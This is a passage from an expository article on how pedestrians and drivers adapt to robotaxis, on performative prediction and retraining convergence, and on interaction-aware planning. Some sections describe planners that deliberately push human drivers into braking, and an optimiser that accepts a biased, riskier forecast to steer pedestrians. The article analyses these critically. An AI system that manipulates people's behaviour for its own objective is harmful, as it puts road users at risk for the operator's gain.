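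### Millard-Ball's game of chicken

The theory outlined in the first section, that pedestrians will behave like the control group, predates both experiments. Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, starts from the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A player who would rather die than swerve will beat anyone who wouldn't. On most streets today, he says, pedestrians give way to cars even when they have priority, because they have far more to lose.

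The argument can be reduced to an inequality. A pedestrian steps out if

$$b > p\,c$$

where $b$ is the value of the time saved, $c$ is the harm of being hit and $p$ is the chance that the car fails to stop. With a human driver, $p$ is small but $c$ is so large that waiting is usually the better choice. With a car that always stops, $p$ is close to zero, and saving even a few seconds is reason enough to step out. The car can't bluff its way out of this by pretending to be reckless, because everyone knows that its makers programmed it to be careful.

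Millard-Ball's argument applies only if the car can see far enough and is travelling slowly enough to brake in time. He extends it to cyclists, who could ride in the middle of a lane, and to automated cars, which could cut in front of each other knowing that the other car would brake. He concludes that automated cars would be slow in dense city centres. In a passage that UC Santa Cruz quotes, he compares riding in one to driving down a street full of unaccompanied five-year-olds. He also concludes that some trips would shift to walking and cycling.

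This theory describes how pedestrians eventually behave once they know how the car behaves, but not how they learn this or how long it takes. The relevant $p$ is the pedestrian's own estimate, and a person who has never met a robotaxi may put it higher than for a human driver. If the theory is right, people should step out more often as they gain experience of a car that reliably stops, mainly in front of vehicles they can recognise as automated. UC Santa Cruz's *driving change* reported at the time that Millard-Ball had not yet tested the idea himself.

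### Pedestrians who meet the car more than once

The control group at the bridge behaved much as the theory predicts, but they were driving a car on a screen. Some experiments with pedestrians include enough encounters to look for the same learning, but the way they were analysed hides it. Soni and Fox's trial had 20 crossings per person but pooled them. *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians* reports an experiment in a Gothenburg parking garage, where each participant had 17 encounters in four blocks, first with an ordinary vehicle and then with an automated one. The researchers treated the first nine encounters as training and analysed only the last eight. That was reasonable for studying how safe people felt and whether signals from the vehicle helped, but a study of adaptation would need the first nine too.

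*Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles* put 30 people in virtual reality with automated cars that drove defensively, normally or aggressively, at crossings with and without signals. Driving style affected how much people trusted the car, and the size of the effect depended on whether there was a signal. Trust was strongly correlated with some behaviours, including how long people spent jaywalking. This makes it plausible that a car's driving style could change how people cross by changing their trust, but the experiment did not follow people as they got used to one style.

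A repeated-trials study for pedestrians could borrow the design of the bridge game. One group would meet a car that always stops, and another would meet a car that sometimes keeps going, over the same number of crossings. The researchers would plot the share of each group that steps out at each encounter. Participants should walk rather than press a button, because pressing a button has no consequences for someone who misjudges the car. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* cites earlier work that favours realistic walking over button presses.

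### Exploitation and vandalism on the street

People get in the way of robotaxis for different reasons. Exploitation, in Millard-Ball's sense, means relying on the car's caution to gain time or priority, as when someone crosses against the lights because the car will stop. Vandalism and harassment are aimed at the car, its owner or the people inside. Both kinds of behaviour can appear in a log as a person in front of a stationary car, but they call for different predictions. Exploitation should become rarer if the car yields less readily, while someone who wants to damage the car would not have the same reason to stop.

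Much of the reported trouble is of the second kind. 404 Media's *men harassed a woman in a driverless waymo* mentions people kicking the vehicles or standing on top of them. SFist, a San Francisco news site, mentions pranksters disabling the cars by putting orange cones on their hoods. These acts don't get anyone across the road faster, so they don't support the theory.

*Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem*, an opinion piece from Changing Lanes, claims that people are exploiting robotaxis. It says that pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers in Phoenix are beginning to learn that an automated vehicle will not assert its right of way, and predicts that delivery drivers will start to double-park in front of robotaxis. But it gives no counts, and its opening scene, of a man crossing against the signal, is imagined. It also treats exploitation and harassment as one problem. It proposes a loud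 alarm and public disapproval for anyone who interferes with a car. This may deter a vandal, but it is harder to see how the car would decide when to sound the alarm at someone who is merely crossing.

Some people's experience ought to make them more careful around Waymos. 404 Media cites NBC News interviews with 30 crossing guards in San Francisco, a quarter of whom reported a close call with a Waymo at a crosswalk. In Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026), one reader describes nearly being hit by a Waymo while cycling, but two others were pleasantly surprised by how calm they felt as passengers. These few accounts come from people who chose to write in or happened to be interviewed, so they can't show how common either experience is. But they suggest that residents may be learning opposite things about the same cars, depending on whether they ride in them or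 encounter them on the street.

The best field evidence of exploitation is still the smaller gaps that drivers leave when they move in front of automated vehicles, although those measurements can't show whether drivers learned to do this. To find out whether pedestrians are learning to exploit the cars, a company could pick crossings that its cars pass every day and record each month how often people step out when a car is a given number of seconds away. Reviewers would need a separate code for people who stay in front of the car after they could have finished crossing.

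### A crosswalk where the cars did not stop

Millard-Ball assumes that the car always yields. In December 2024, Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post reported that Waymo's cars often did not yield. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) describes how Fowler would step onto the marked crosswalk on his street in San Francisco, look at the approaching Waymo and wait to see whether it stopped. In one week he recorded more than a dozen that drove past him. Waymo told him that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will really cross.

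This is the feedback loop from the first section in reverse. If someone steps out and then waits to see what the car does, the predictor may forecast that they won't cross. The car keeps going, so the person has to keep waiting, and the forecast comes true. If the company trains on that encounter, its data includes one more pedestrian who stepped onto a crosswalk and let the car pass. Fowler objected that the law requires the car to stop, whatever its software predicts he will do.

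He also said the experience had taught his family that "the safest place around an autonomous vehicle is inside it". This is adaptation in the opposite direction from the one Millard-Ball predicted, although it comes from a single household. The test was also informal. Ionescu's account omits how many cars stopped and how often human drivers did at the same crosswalk, and a reporter testing the cars may wait at the kerb differently from someone hurrying to work. The test does show that pedestrians could not count on a Waymo to yield even before the company's move to more assertive driving became widely known.

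### Waymo's change of driving style

In 2025, reporters and researchers noticed that Waymo's cars in San Francisco had become less deferential. SFist, citing a June report in the San Francisco Chronicle, described cars that start rolling forward at a crosswalk when a pedestrian has nearly crossed. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco who had been documenting the cars' behaviour, saw "a lot more anticipation and assertiveness".

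In an interview in WRVO's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), Katherine Bindley, who covered the change for the Wall Street Journal, said that when a Waymo and another car reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo used to let the other car go every time. Now, if the Waymo arrives first, it is more likely to go first. People had also seen Waymos change lanes without signalling, and police in San Bruno stopped one for an illegal U-turn. Waymo told Bindley that it does not intend its cars to bend the rules, so these may be errors rather than part of the new style.

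Waymo made the change partly because passive cars disrupt traffic. David Margines, a product director at the company, told the Chronicle that engineers also wanted passengers to arrive sooner, and that assertive driving makes the cars more predictable because it is what people expect of other drivers. The 36 drives are a reason to check the claim about predictability, because participants in that study learned to anticipate an assertive car and used what they had learned to get past it. Being predictable helps a car only if people who anticipate its next move make room for it.

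None of these reports measures how the public responded. Riggs documented the cars' behaviour, and the people reporters interviewed described individual encounters. Waymo could measure this, since its cars record what everyone around them does, but the figures it gave reporters concern safety. WRVO's interview includes the company's claim that its cars have 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers. A crash rate doesn't measure the public's response, because it could stay the same whether pedestrians became more careful or became bolder around cars that brake well.

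A change of this kind could still serve as a natural experiment, in which a company changes something for its own reasons and researchers compare what happened before and after. If Waymo released the new style on a known date $T$, an analyst could fit the share of pedestrians who step out in front of its cars as

$$m(t) = a + d\,t + \big(b + c\,(t - T)\big)\,\mathbb{1}[t \ge T]$$

$a$ and $d$ describe the level and trend before the release. The jump at the release, $b$, mostly reflects reactions, because people have had no time to learn about the new style and are responding to what the car in front of them is doing. Adaptation would appear in $c$, the change in trend afterwards. The public reports give no single date for $T$. SFist wrote of a shift over "recent weeks or months", and Bindley said in December that at least some of the cars were driving differently. If the software reached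 the fleet gradually, a sudden reaction would look like a slow trend, which the analyst might mistake for adaptation.

Running old and new software side by side on the same streets avoids the problem of dates, but it misses any change in behaviour that affects both versions equally. Suppose that on the first day 30 in 100 pedestrians step out in front of cars with the old software, and 24 in 100 in front of cars with the new. Three months later the figures are 25 and 19. The difference is still six, which is the reaction to the new software. But both figures have fallen by five, perhaps because pedestrians can't tell the versions apart and have learned to be warier of every Waymo. To detect that learning, the company would have to update the whole fleet in some cities, leave other cities on the old software, and compare the trends.

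Companies can carry out safety recalls as software updates, which at least gives those updates public dates, but other things may change at the same time. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a recall over how the cars handle closed freeway lanes and intersections where police direct the traffic. Two days before the recall, Waymo had suspended driving on interstate highways nationwide. Simply comparing drivers' behaviour before and after the recall would mix the effect of the new software with the effect of moving the cars onto slower roads.

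## Working out whether retraining settles down

A team that finds people changing their behaviour around its robot will usually retrain the predictor, and must then work out whether it can ever stop retraining. In the first section's example, the forecast error halved with every round, so the forecasts would approach 60 in 100 pedestrians stepping out, the point at which forecast and behaviour agree. With stronger feedback, the forecasts might never match the behaviour.

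*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which retraining settles. It starts from the distribution map $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, the distribution of data that people produce once a model with parameters $\theta$ is in use. For a robot car, the map describes how pedestrians would behave around a car running that model. Engineers can observe $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ only for the models they have deployed.

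Repeated retraining means fitting each new model to the data that the last one produced:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

Here $z$ is one observation, the loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ penalises the model's error on it, and $\arg\min$ picks the parameters with the lowest average loss. A stable point is a model that this step leaves unchanged because it already fits the data its own deployment produces.

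Only a deployment counts as a round of the feedback loop. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues point out in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* that updating a model's parameters doesn't change the data until someone deploys the updated model. A team that retrains every night but releases once a month therefore completes one round a month.

### A worked example with pedestrian gaps

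Suppose, as an invented example, that a robot car forecasts $\theta$, the gap in seconds that pedestrians need before they step out in front of it. With a smaller $\theta$, the car expects people to step out sooner, so it yields earlier. Pedestrians respond, and their mean accepted gap becomes $a + b\theta$, where $b$ is the strength of the feedback. If the forecast falls by one second, the mean gap falls by $b$ seconds, or rises by $|b|$ seconds if $b$ is negative.

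If the loss is the squared error, the best forecast is the mean gap in the latest data, so retraining gives

$$\theta_{t+1} = a + b\,\theta_t$$

If $a = 1$, $b = 0.6$ and the first forecast is 4 seconds, pedestrians accept 3.4 seconds on average, so the engineers retrain the model to predict 3.4. The car now yields earlier and people accept 3.04, then 2.82 after the next retraining. Each round removes 40% of the remaining distance to the stable point, $a/(1-b) = 2.5$ seconds.

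If $b$ is negative, people wait for larger gaps when the car yields earlier. For example, they might wait for a comfortable gap if the car yields early, but lose patience and squeeze through a small one if it yields late. Fybish and Susnjak call this kind of loop self-negating. With each retraining, the forecast jumps to the other side of the stable point.

| Mean accepted gap | Forecasts in successive rounds | Result |
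|---|---|---|
| $1 + 0.6\theta$ | 4, 3.4, 3.04, 2.82 | approaches 2.5 from above |
| $4.5 - 0.8\theta$ | 4, 1.3, 3.46, 1.73 | alternates around 2.5 and slowly closes in |
| $-0.5 + 1.2\theta$ | 4, 4.3, 4.66, 5.09 | moves away from 2.5 |

All three have a stable point at 2.5. In the last row, a forecast of exactly 2.5 would stay there, but retraining moves any other forecast further away. A forecast of 2.4 becomes 2.38, then 2.36, then 2.33, as the car yields earlier and people step out closer to it each time. Gaps can't shrink below zero, so the straight line must bend somewhere, and retraining might eventually settle with a car that stops for everyone.

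The existence of a stable point requires much weaker conditions than convergence, so a stable point can exist without retraining ever reaching it. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, traces the existence result to the economists Grunberg and Modigliani, who needed only a continuous relation between predictions and outcomes.

### Why weak feedback makes retraining settle

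Perdomo and colleagues' condition for convergence uses three numbers. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can shift when the model changes:

$$W_1\big(\mathcal{D}(\theta), \mathcal{D}(\theta')\big) \le \varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$$

$W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the observations in one distribution to turn it into the other. The smoothness $\beta$ limits how much the slope of the loss changes when an observation or the model changes. The strong convexity $\gamma$ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum. If

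$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

then there is exactly one stable point, and retraining approaches it from any starting model.

We can see why by comparing two deployed models a distance $\Delta$ apart, which produce data that differ by at most $\varepsilon\Delta$. At the model that best fits the first set of data, the average loss on that set has zero slope, and the average loss on the second set has a slope of at most $\beta\varepsilon\Delta$. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least $\gamma$, the minimum for the second set is at most $\beta\varepsilon\Delta/\gamma$ away. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the two models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If this factor is less than one, the distance shrinks every round, so when one of the models is the stable point, the other must approach it.

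A sharply curved loss helps retraining settle because it limits how far the best fit moves when the data shift. If the loss is nearly flat, a small shift in the data can move the best fit a long way, and the new model then shifts the data again.

If the loss in the gap example is $\tfrac12(z-\theta)^2$, where $z$ is one pedestrian's accepted gap, its slope is $\theta - z$, so $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 1. If everyone's gap shifts by the same amount, $\varepsilon$ is $|b|$. The condition is then that $b$ lies between −1 and 1, which is consistent with the table.

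Retraining can meet the condition and still settle slowly. With $b = 0.6$, a forecast that starts 1.5 seconds from the stable point comes within 0.05 seconds of it after seven rounds. With $b = 0.95$, this takes 67 rounds, which is more than five years of monthly releases.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that dropping any one assumption can break the result. With a linear loss, which has no curvature, retraining can jump between 1 and −1 forever, however weak the feedback. Retraining can also fail to settle when people respond in an abrupt, all-or-nothing way. In one example, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 if it is lower, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever and no stable point exists. Pedestrians would produce this pattern if they all waited when a car slowed down but all hurried across in front of it when it kept its speed.

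These examples show that no higher limit would guarantee convergence in general, but retraining can still settle in a particular case that exceeds the limit. Perdomo and colleagues used records of 18,357 people to simulate loan applicants who adjust their finances to suit a bank's model. Retraining converged in a few rounds for small values of $\varepsilon$ and diverged for large ones, though only the smallest value they tried, 0.01, was within the limit. If a team's estimate of $\varepsilon$ exceeds the limit, convergence is no longer guaranteed, but the team can't conclude that retraining will diverge.

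The assumptions fit simple statistical models better than the neural networks robots use, because a neural network's loss is generally not strongly convex in its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) gets closer to practice by making the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. This suits a robot, because two networks with different weights but identical forecasts would make the car drive the same way. The original assumptions are still common, and *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) uses all three.

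### Estimating the feedback from two retrainings

A team doesn't know $b$ in advance, but two rounds of retraining may be enough to estimate it. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies a general version of the rule $a + b\theta$ and divides each change in the forecast by the change before it. In the gap example, the forecast falls by 0.6 seconds and then by 0.36, so $b = 0.36/0.6 = 0.6$. Then $a = 3.4 - 0.6\times4 = 1$, and the stable point is 2.5. The team could deploy 2.5 directly instead of approaching it over many releases. The method works even when each round of retraining moves the forecast further from the stable point. For example, forecasts of 4, 4.3 and 4.66 give $b = 1.2$ and the same stable point.

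The calculation needs precise data. Suppose the engineers base each forecast on 100 pedestrians whose gaps have a standard deviation of one second, so that a typical average is off by a tenth of a second. If the first average is 0.1 too high and the second 0.1 too low, the forecasts run 4, 3.5, 3.0. The estimate of $b$ is then 1, which would mean there is no stable point. With the same amount of data, the forecast would also keep varying around 2.5 by about an eighth of a second after it had settled, and engineers could mistake this for continuing adaptation. Hardt adds that the method fails if behaviour is also drifting for other reasons, because the ratio then combines the effects of drift and feedback.

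Hardt also shows that a penalty on large predictions can make retraining settle under arbitrarily strong positive feedback. Suppose that people's mean gap is $1 + 1.2\theta$ when the forecast is $\theta$, so that under plain retraining the forecast grows without limit. If engineers add $0.5\theta^2$ to the squared error $(z-\theta)^2$, each round of retraining changes the forecast from $\theta$ to $(1 + 1.2\theta)/1.5$, and it settles at 3.33 seconds. But pedestrians then accept a mean gap of 5 seconds, so the forecast remains 1.67 seconds too low.

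Hardt acknowledges that this process preserves a direction, such as the ranking of alternatives, but not the absolute numbers. That may be enough for a website that ranks videos. But a robot needs the number of seconds, so its engineers would have to correct the forecast using an estimate of $b$.

### A stable forecast may not be the best one

The stable point is the model that best fits the data it produces. The optimal point is the model with the lowest loss once people have responded to it. It minimises what Perdomo and colleagues call the performative risk:

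$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

In this formula, changing $\theta$ changes both the forecast and the behaviour being forecast. Each round of retraining accounts only for the change in the forecast, because it treats the latest data as fixed.

In the gap example with $a = 1$, $b = 0.6$ and the loss $\tfrac12(z-\theta)^2$, the stable and optimal points are both 2.5, provided that the spread of people's gaps does not depend on the forecast. Now suppose the company also wants its cars to spend less time waiting. A larger $\theta$ makes the car yield later, so the engineers reward it by subtracting $0.1\theta$ from the loss:

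$$\ell(z;\theta) = \tfrac12(z-\theta)^2 - 0.1\,\theta$$

Retraining now sets the forecast $\theta$ 0.1 seconds above the mean gap in the latest data. The forecast settles at 2.75 seconds, the solution of $\theta = 1.1 + 0.6\theta$, and people's mean gap is then 2.65 seconds.

An optimiser that knew how people respond would go further. Each second it adds to the forecast also adds 0.6 seconds to people's gaps, so the forecast error grows by only 0.4 seconds. The performative risk, leaving out a constant for the spread of the gaps, is

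$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \tfrac12(1-0.4\,\theta)^2 - 0.1\,\theta$$

and its minimum is at 3.125 seconds. People's true mean gap is then 2.875, so the forecast is a quarter of a second too long. The optimiser accepts this bias because the forecast moves people towards waiting longer, an incentive that matters again when engineers choose how to update the predictor. The error is also on the dangerous side, since the car expects pedestrians to hold back more than they do.

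The two points can differ even if accuracy is the only aim. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a model predicts the toss of a biased coin whose chance of landing heads rises with the forecast. With suitable numbers, the stable forecast is 75% and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal forecast is 83%, although the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin less random, which reduces the prediction error by more than the bias adds. Optimising a predictor in this way could similarly lead to driving that makes pedestrians more predictable, whether or not that suits them.

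Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and optimal points lie within $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$ of each other, where $L_z$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data. This bound guarantees that the points are close only when the feedback is weak. In the gap example, if all gaps and forecasts lie between 0 and 5 seconds, the bound is 6 seconds, which is wider than the whole range, although the actual difference is only 0.375 seconds.

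Stability is also easier to check than optimality. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a team can test whether a model is stable by refitting it to the data it produces when deployed, but can show that it is optimal only by comparing it with every alternative, each on the data that alternative would produce. Some of Lee and Zrnic's methods for approaching the optimum deploy two slightly altered models, for instance to two halves of the population, and move towards the better one. A robot company using these methods would be testing driving styles on the public, including some that it expects to be worse.

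### People who remember earlier versions

Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe this assumption as people responding to every model as if it were the first one deployed. The assumption is reasonable for reactions within an encounter, but adaptation depends on which robots people have met before.

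Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, add this memory. They let the data in each round depend on the previous round's data as well as on the current model:

$$d_t = \mathrm{Tr}(d_{t-1};\theta_t)$$

The transition map $\mathrm{Tr}$ describes how a population's behaviour moves from one round to the next. If $\varepsilon$ now limits the influence of both past behaviour and the current model, retraining settles when

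$$\varepsilon\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\right) < 1$$

When $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are equal, this lowers the limit on $\varepsilon$ from 1 to $1/2$. Brown and colleagues give an example in which retraining fails for any $\varepsilon$ above $1/2$.

To see why in the gap example, suppose that people's mean gap is now 1 second, plus 0.6 times the forecast, plus 0.6 times the mean gap in the previous round. Retraining has just set the forecast equal to that previous mean gap, so for a forecast of $\theta$ the new mean gap is $1 + 1.2\theta$. Starting from 4 seconds, the next two forecasts are 5.8 and 7.96 seconds. Running two software versions side by side for a week would measure only the immediate effect of the forecast, 0.6, and so would suggest that retraining is safe.

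Waiting for people to get used to each release wouldn't help here. If the forecast stays fixed, the gaps grow to $2.5 + 1.5\theta$, so the long-run feedback is 1.5.

People may instead respond in the usual way but slowly. Suppose that in each round the mean gap moves a quarter of the way from its old value to $1 + 0.6\theta$. Starting from 4 seconds, retraining after every round gives forecasts of 3.85, 3.72 and 3.59. The forecast still approaches 2.5, but each round removes only a tenth of the remaining distance. A team that stopped retraining once the forecast changed by less than 0.15 seconds would stop while it was still more than a second too high. Small changes between releases can mean that retraining has nearly settled or only that people are adapting slowly.

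Brown and colleagues compare retraining every round with waiting for behaviour to settle before retraining. They simulated loan applicants in three groups, two of which responded to older versions of the bank's model. Retraining every round took less time overall, but waiting took fewer retrainings when the feedback was weak or moderate. A robot team might prefer fewer retrainings because it has to test every release for safety, but while it waits, its robots keep using a predictor that the team knows is out of date.

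### When the streets change as well

Lee and Zrnic's framework, introduced in the first section, adds people who don't respond to the model. If they contribute a share $\alpha$ of the data, the factor by which each retraining multiplies the error becomes $(1-\alpha)\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. Retraining can therefore settle even when it would diverge if everyone responded to the model.

Suppose that half of all pedestrians respond as in the last row of the table, with a mean gap of $-0.5 + 1.2\theta$, while the other half accept 2.5 seconds whatever the car does. The overall mean is

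$$\tfrac12(-0.5+1.2\,\theta) + \tfrac12(2.5) = 1 + 0.6\,\theta$$

which is the example that settled at 2.5.

Now suppose that in winter the people who ignore the car's behaviour need 3.5 seconds, because the road is icy. For any given forecast, the overall mean gap rises by half a second, but the stable point moves from 2.5 to 3.75 seconds. The feedback multiplies the effect of the ice by 2.5, because each retrained forecast makes the responsive pedestrians wait longer too. Engineers who compared only the start and end of the winter could attribute the full 1.25-second increase to the weather alone.

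If conditions keep changing, the stable point moves and retraining lags behind it. In this example, if the stable point rises by 0.1 seconds between releases, the forecast ends up about 0.25 seconds behind. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total extra loss from retraining, compared with always using the current stable model, depends on how far the stable point moves. In their simulation of 30,000 credit customers, a larger share of unresponsive people reduced this extra loss when those people's data stayed the same, and increased it when it changed at random every round.

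### Which assumptions fail on the road

The theory requires that a small update to the model changes people's behaviour only slightly. Each pedestrian either steps out or waits, but the average over many people can still change smoothly if they switch at different points. The planner is a bigger problem because a whole fleet can switch at the same point. If every car brakes when the forecast falls below 3 seconds, then retraining that lowers a forecast from 3.05 to 2.95 seconds makes every car brake where none did before, and people may respond as if the update were a large one.

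If the response is curved, there may also be several stable points, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note. One might have assertive cars and patient pedestrians, and another might have cars that yield to everyone and pedestrians who expect them to. Retraining could settle at either, depending on the first policy, and the team couldn't tell from the prediction error alone which is better for the people using the street.

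Pedestrians also differ from one another. Suppose that half accept $0.5 + 0.6\theta$ seconds and the other half accept $1.5 + 0.6\theta$. A single forecast for both groups settles at 2.5 seconds, which is correct on average but half a second too high for the first group, which accepts 2 seconds, and half a second too low for the second, which accepts 3.

Making separate forecasts would fix this, but could stop retraining from settling if the groups differ in how strongly they respond. Hardt shows that when each kind of case has its own feedback, retraining is sure to settle for all of them if the strongest feedback is below the limit. Suppose $b$ is 1.1 for commuters who meet the car daily and 0.1 for visitors. A shared forecast would settle because its feedback is the average, 0.6, but a separate forecast for commuters would diverge.

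The basic theory also covers only one operator. Suppose two companies run robotaxis on the same streets, and pedestrians, who can't tell the cars apart, accept a mean gap of $a + 0.6\theta_A + 0.6\theta_B$. Company A could change its own forecast, measure feedback of 0.6 and conclude that retraining will settle. That would be true if company B never retrained, but if both retrain, the combined feedback is 1.2 and both forecasts can diverge. Brown and colleagues cite work by Narang and colleagues that extends the theory to competing operators, but a company applying it would need to know when its rivals change their software.

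The basic theory also assumes that each round's data show people's full response to the current model. But a company that releases software every few weeks will often retrain on data from people who are still learning about the previous version. Brown and colleagues concede that there is no clear way to check in practice whether a fixed transition map exists, let alone how sensitive it is. They advise reading their guarantees as conditional statements that retraining makes sense if the world is not too sensitive to the model or to its own history.

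A robot team can at least look for signs that this condition fails. For every release, it could record the forecast and the observed mean gap, separately for places where people meet the car often and places where they rarely do. If the changes between releases grow, or the gaps keep changing while the software stays the same, the team should not count on the next retraining to stabilise the forecasts and gaps.

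## Predicting how people react within one encounter

The forecasts in the retraining examples did not depend on the car's plan, so any change in how the car drove made them out of date. A predictor that takes the plan as an input can change its forecast as soon as the planner evaluates a faster approach, before anyone has encountered the faster car. This works for people's reactions within an encounter, but not for how they adapt over repeated encounters.

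Engineers can build reaction into a predictor in several ways, listed here roughly in order of how much of it they represent.

| Approach | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal prediction, which ignores the robot's plan | Recent movements and the road layout | Likely paths for each person |
| Conditional prediction | The same, plus a candidate plan for the robot | The paths people took in the data when the robot moved that way |
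| Interventional prediction | The same as for conditional prediction | The paths people would take if the robot carried out the plan, whatever its reason for doing so |
| Joint prediction and planning | Recent movements and the robot's destination | Paths for the people and the robot together |
| Game-theoretic model | Current positions and what each side wants | A plan for each side that is best given the other's |

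### The freezing robot

*Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017) says that nearly every study of robots among people before 2010 used a "predict-then-act" design. The software predicted where people would go, treated the predictions as moving obstacles and looked for a path between them. This takes little computation, because the software makes one prediction per person and reuses it for every plan the robot might consider.

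*Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes how the design fails. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. This is the original freezing robot problem. It differs from the version in the first section, where pedestrians learn that they can push in front of the robot, because here the robot freezes even among people willing to let it through. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) adds that a usable path typically exists.

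Suppose a robot 0.7 metres wide meets three people in a corridor four metres wide. If the predictor can only place each person within a strip 1.4 metres wide, the strips cover the whole corridor and the robot stops. A better predictor would narrow the strips, but Trautman and Krause argue that the problem has little to do with the individual forecasts or their uncertainty. Even if the predictor knew exactly where the three people would walk if the robot weren't there, the robot might still have no path. If each person is half a metre wide and they are evenly spaced, the gaps are only about 0.63 metres. In reality, someone would move over by a few centimetres to let the robot through. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) counts growing uncertainty as one cause of freezing, but agrees that perfect individual forecasts would not prevent it without a model of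 cooperation.

A self-driving car waiting to merge into dense traffic has the same difficulty if its predictor expects every driver to hold their speed. Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018) note in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* that ignoring how drivers react to the car can also be dangerous. For example, a driver may be slowing only because the car has started to move over. If the predictor expects the slowing to continue and the car hesitates, the driver may close the gap just as the car tries again.

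### Planning through the driver's best response

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, gave the planner a model of how a driver would respond to each plan. Their method solves one optimisation problem inside another:

$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R}\; R_R\big(x_0, u_R, u_H^*(x_0,u_R)\big)$$

$$u_H^*(x_0,u_R) \approx \arg\max_{u_H}\; R_H(x_0, u_R, u_H)$$

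Here $x_0$ is the current state of both cars, $u_R$ and $u_H$ are the actions of the robot and the driver over the next few moments, and $R_R$ and $R_H$ are their total rewards. The second line gives the driver's best response to a given robot plan. The first line gives the plan with the highest total reward for the robot, taking that response into account. This is the same kind of Stackelberg game that the car solved in the 36 simulated drives.

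The driver's reward is a weighted sum of features such as speed, position in the lane and distance from other cars. Sadigh and colleagues use inverse reinforcement learning to infer the weights from recorded driving, assuming that drivers choose actions with higher rewards more often.

An invented example shows what the inner problem changes. Suppose the robot can merge more or less abruptly. Let $d$ be how much the driver behind would have to slow, in km/h, to keep their usual gap, and let $s$ be how much they do slow. The driver dislikes both slowing down and following too closely. The robot gains by merging early but loses if the gap ends up short:

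$$R_H = -s^2-(d-s)^2, \qquad R_R = 6d-(d-s)^2$$

The driver's best response is $s = d/2$. A planner that expects no reaction sets $s$ to zero and chooses $d = 3$. A planner that expects this response chooses $d = 12$ and predicts that the driver will slow by 6 km/h. The robot's reward is then 36 if the driver slows as predicted, but −72 if the driver doesn't slow at all. The gentler merge, $d = 3$, would have earned 9 without any reaction from the driver.

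In Sadigh and colleagues' simulations, a planner that treated the human driver as a moving obstacle merged behind them, while the new planner merged ahead because it predicted that the driver would brake. At a four-way stop, the car backed up slightly to get the other driver to go first. These manoeuvres came out of the optimisation, and the researchers did not program them. Their user study suggested that the car could produce the intended reactions in real people.

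The method takes more computation than predicting the driver's actions first and then planning around them, because the planner must solve the driver's optimization problem again for every plan it considers. It also assumes that the driver can tell what the robot is about to do, which is reasonable only over a short time. The researchers learned the driver's reward from a single person, who drove among automated cars on precomputed routes.

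Drivers may want different things. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) lets the car learn about a driver during the encounter by rewarding actions that reduce its uncertainty about the driver's style or attention. For example, the car might inch into an intersection to see whether the driver lets it through. In tests, this worked significantly better than passive observation.

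Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, tested one of Sadigh and colleagues' controllers on 20 people in a virtual-reality motorway merge. Each person drove 40 trials, half with another participant and half with the controller, but believed the other participant was driving the other car every time. The cars collided in about 1% of trials between people and 3% with the controller, a difference that was not statistically significant. But participants spent longer looking at the automated car and felt safe less often after meeting it.

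The cars had different colours, and 13 participants noticed that cars of some colours drove differently. Several described the automated ones as unpredictable or aggressive. Five of the 13 said they responded by taking the initiative, for instance by speeding up to get ahead, while seven said they became more cautious. The controller would therefore have had to work out which kind of driver it was facing within the few seconds of a merge. The researchers had to retune the controller's reward weights for their simulator, so another version might drive less awkwardly.

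### Learning reactions from data

Engineers can train a predictor on recorded encounters and give it the robot's plan as an input, rather than assume what drivers want. In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021) express the planner's question as "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" The predictor returns a probability distribution over B's future paths.

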